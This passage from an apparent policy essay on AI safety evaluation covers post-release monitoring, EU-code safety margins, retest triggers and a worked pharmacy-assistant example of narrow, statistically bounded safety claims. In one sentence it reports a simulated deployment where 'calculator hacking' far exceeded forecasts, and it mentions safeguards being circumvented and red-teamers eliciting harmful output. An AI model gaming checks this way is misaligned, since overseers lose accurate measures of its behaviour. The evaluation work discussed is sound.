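Monitoring covers the inputs users actually send and how those inputs change over time, which no test before release can fully do. NIST recommends comparing inputs in use with those in the tests and setting alerts for when they diverge. The EU code's examples of monitoring include user feedback, rewards for people who find faults, and privacy-protecting analysis of logs. Developers who sign the code must also give outside evaluators access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless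 the model counts as "similarly safe or safer".

Monitoring misses harm that happens out of sight, such as when someone follows bad medical advice a month later. It also comes too late for a failure so severe that even one is unacceptable. Flight engineers can stop a test when they see the damping fall, but a developer who monitors only for harm learns about a problem after the harm is done.

### Safety margins

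The EU code requires developers to include a safety margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for improvements in the model after the assessment, abilities that the evaluators failed to draw out, and safeguards that people get around. The code gives no figure for the margin but suggests considering how accurate similar assessments have been.

In OpenAI's simulated deployment of GPT-5.4, a margin of three would have covered the low forecasts for hate, harassment and fabricated facts, but calculator hacking would have needed a margin of 21. A margin that large would have blocked many releases that turned out well, and the next surprise may not be smaller.

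A margin covers errors in a measured quantity, such as a failure rate or a score on a test of hacking skill. It doesn't help with changes that have no scale. An aircraft can fly 15% faster, but nobody knows what it would mean to test an assistant with 15% more tools or in a language 15% further from English.

### Triggers for repeating tests

Developers can also decide in advance which changes will prompt new tests. Under the EU code, they choose when to run lighter tests, using trigger points that can be defined by time, training computation, user access or affordances. They must update their full assessment if a model changes materially, for instance through further training, new tools or more computation for each answer. If they make such a change deliberately, they must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed model. For their most capable models, they must also update their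 report at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model hasn't changed.

These triggers cover changes to the system and its affordances, which staged release and monitoring may catch only after they have caused trouble. They miss changes the developer doesn't know about, such as a customer connecting the model to a payment system. Small changes can also add up without any one being material, and a system that learns after release may change without anyone deciding to change it. Repeating a test reveals only the kinds of failure that the test can detect.

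### Rewriting "the model passed its safety tests"

Suppose a pharmacy chain uses an AI assistant to answer customers' questions about medicines and announces that the model passed its safety tests. A more useful claim would be:

Between 1 and 12 June 2026, version 3 of the assistant answered 600 questions about doses. The company drew them at random from questions that customers had typed in English in May, after at most ten earlier messages in the conversation. The assistant's only tool was a search of product leaflets. Two pharmacists judged none of the answers dangerous. If the trials were independent, the 95% upper limit on the rate of dangerous answers to such questions is 0.5%.

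| Use | Does the claim cover it? |
|---|---|
| A dose question in English in July 2026, after three messages | Yes, if customers' questions have changed little since May |
| The same question in Polish | No, the inputs differ |
| The same question after 60 messages | No, the conversation is too long |
| The same question once the assistant can place orders | No, an error could now lead directly to a delivery |
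| The same question to version 4 | No, the system has changed |
| A question about a medicine launched in 2027 | No, the test is out of date |
| Questions about children's doses | Only as part of the average |

The last row is easy to overlook because those questions belong to the population the company sampled. If they make up 1% of that population, the test contained about six of them. Six safe answers only rule out a failure rate above 39%, by the same calculation that gives 0.5% for 600. The company would need a separate test before making a claim about children.

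A use can also be covered and still be unacceptable. If customers ask 200,000 dosing questions a year, a rate of 0.5% would mean 1,000 dangerous answers. Mukundan and colleagues recommend asking whether a decision remains justified across the whole range of values that the evidence allows, and here it clearly doesn't. To lower the limit to ten dangerous answers a year, the company would need about 60,000 trials without a failure. Alternatively, it could have a pharmacist check the answers.

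Skilled testers might need fewer tests. Kaur imagines a team that could make 90% of unsafe models produce a harmful output, but only 10% of safe ones. If this team tried once and got no harmful output, the odds that the model was unsafe would fall by a factor of nine. With a fixed set of prompts, it would take about 4,400 clean results to shift the odds as much between a failure rate of 0.1% and one of 0.05%. The team's percentages are only illustrative, and the company would have to measure how often its own testers succeed against models it already knows to be safe or unsafe.

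### Narrow claims about general-purpose systems

The developer of a general-purpose chatbot might object that it can't use this kind of claim. The pharmacy knows what its assistant is for, but people ask a chatbot about medicines, divorce, tax and poetry in dozens of languages. A list of covered uses would leave out most of what people use the chatbot for, and someone still has to decide whether to release the whole model. Kuhn's objection to restricted laws also applies here, since any model can pass if its developer narrows the claim enough.

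However, a claim can state its conditions precisely and still cover many subjects. If the developer tests a random sample of all its users' conversations, as in simulated deployment, the sample includes divorce and poetry without anyone listing them. The claim is then limited by date, version and tools. The developer can't foresee every question, but it knows which version it is running and usually decides which tools to provide and how long a conversation can last. It could therefore keep those conditions within the tested range.

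A developer could pass the test by narrowing its claim. To prevent this, it could fix the claim before the test and later publish the share of real use that the claim covers. A claim that covers 80% of conversations is useful, but 2% is too little to support a general release.

A claim can be limited to what the evidence supports without ruling out other uses. Mukundan and colleagues propose a *validity case*, in which an institution states the exact claim it relies on, the evidence for it and the limits of its application. The institution also states what it will do if the evidence turns out not to support the claim, such as permitting fewer uses, collecting more evidence, withdrawing the claim or reconsidering decisions already made. In their example, a system detects a diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Studies supported its use for detection, so the developers could make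 that claim without claiming that the system was safe for medicine in general. Using it to guide treatment in a particular clinic would require further evidence.

This answers the objection for most everyday uses, but less well for models that people can download. The developer of such a model doesn't control which tools it is used with, how long conversations last or even which version people use, since anyone can train it further. The developer can still make an accurate claim about the copy it tested, but often can't find out how many copies in use still resemble it.
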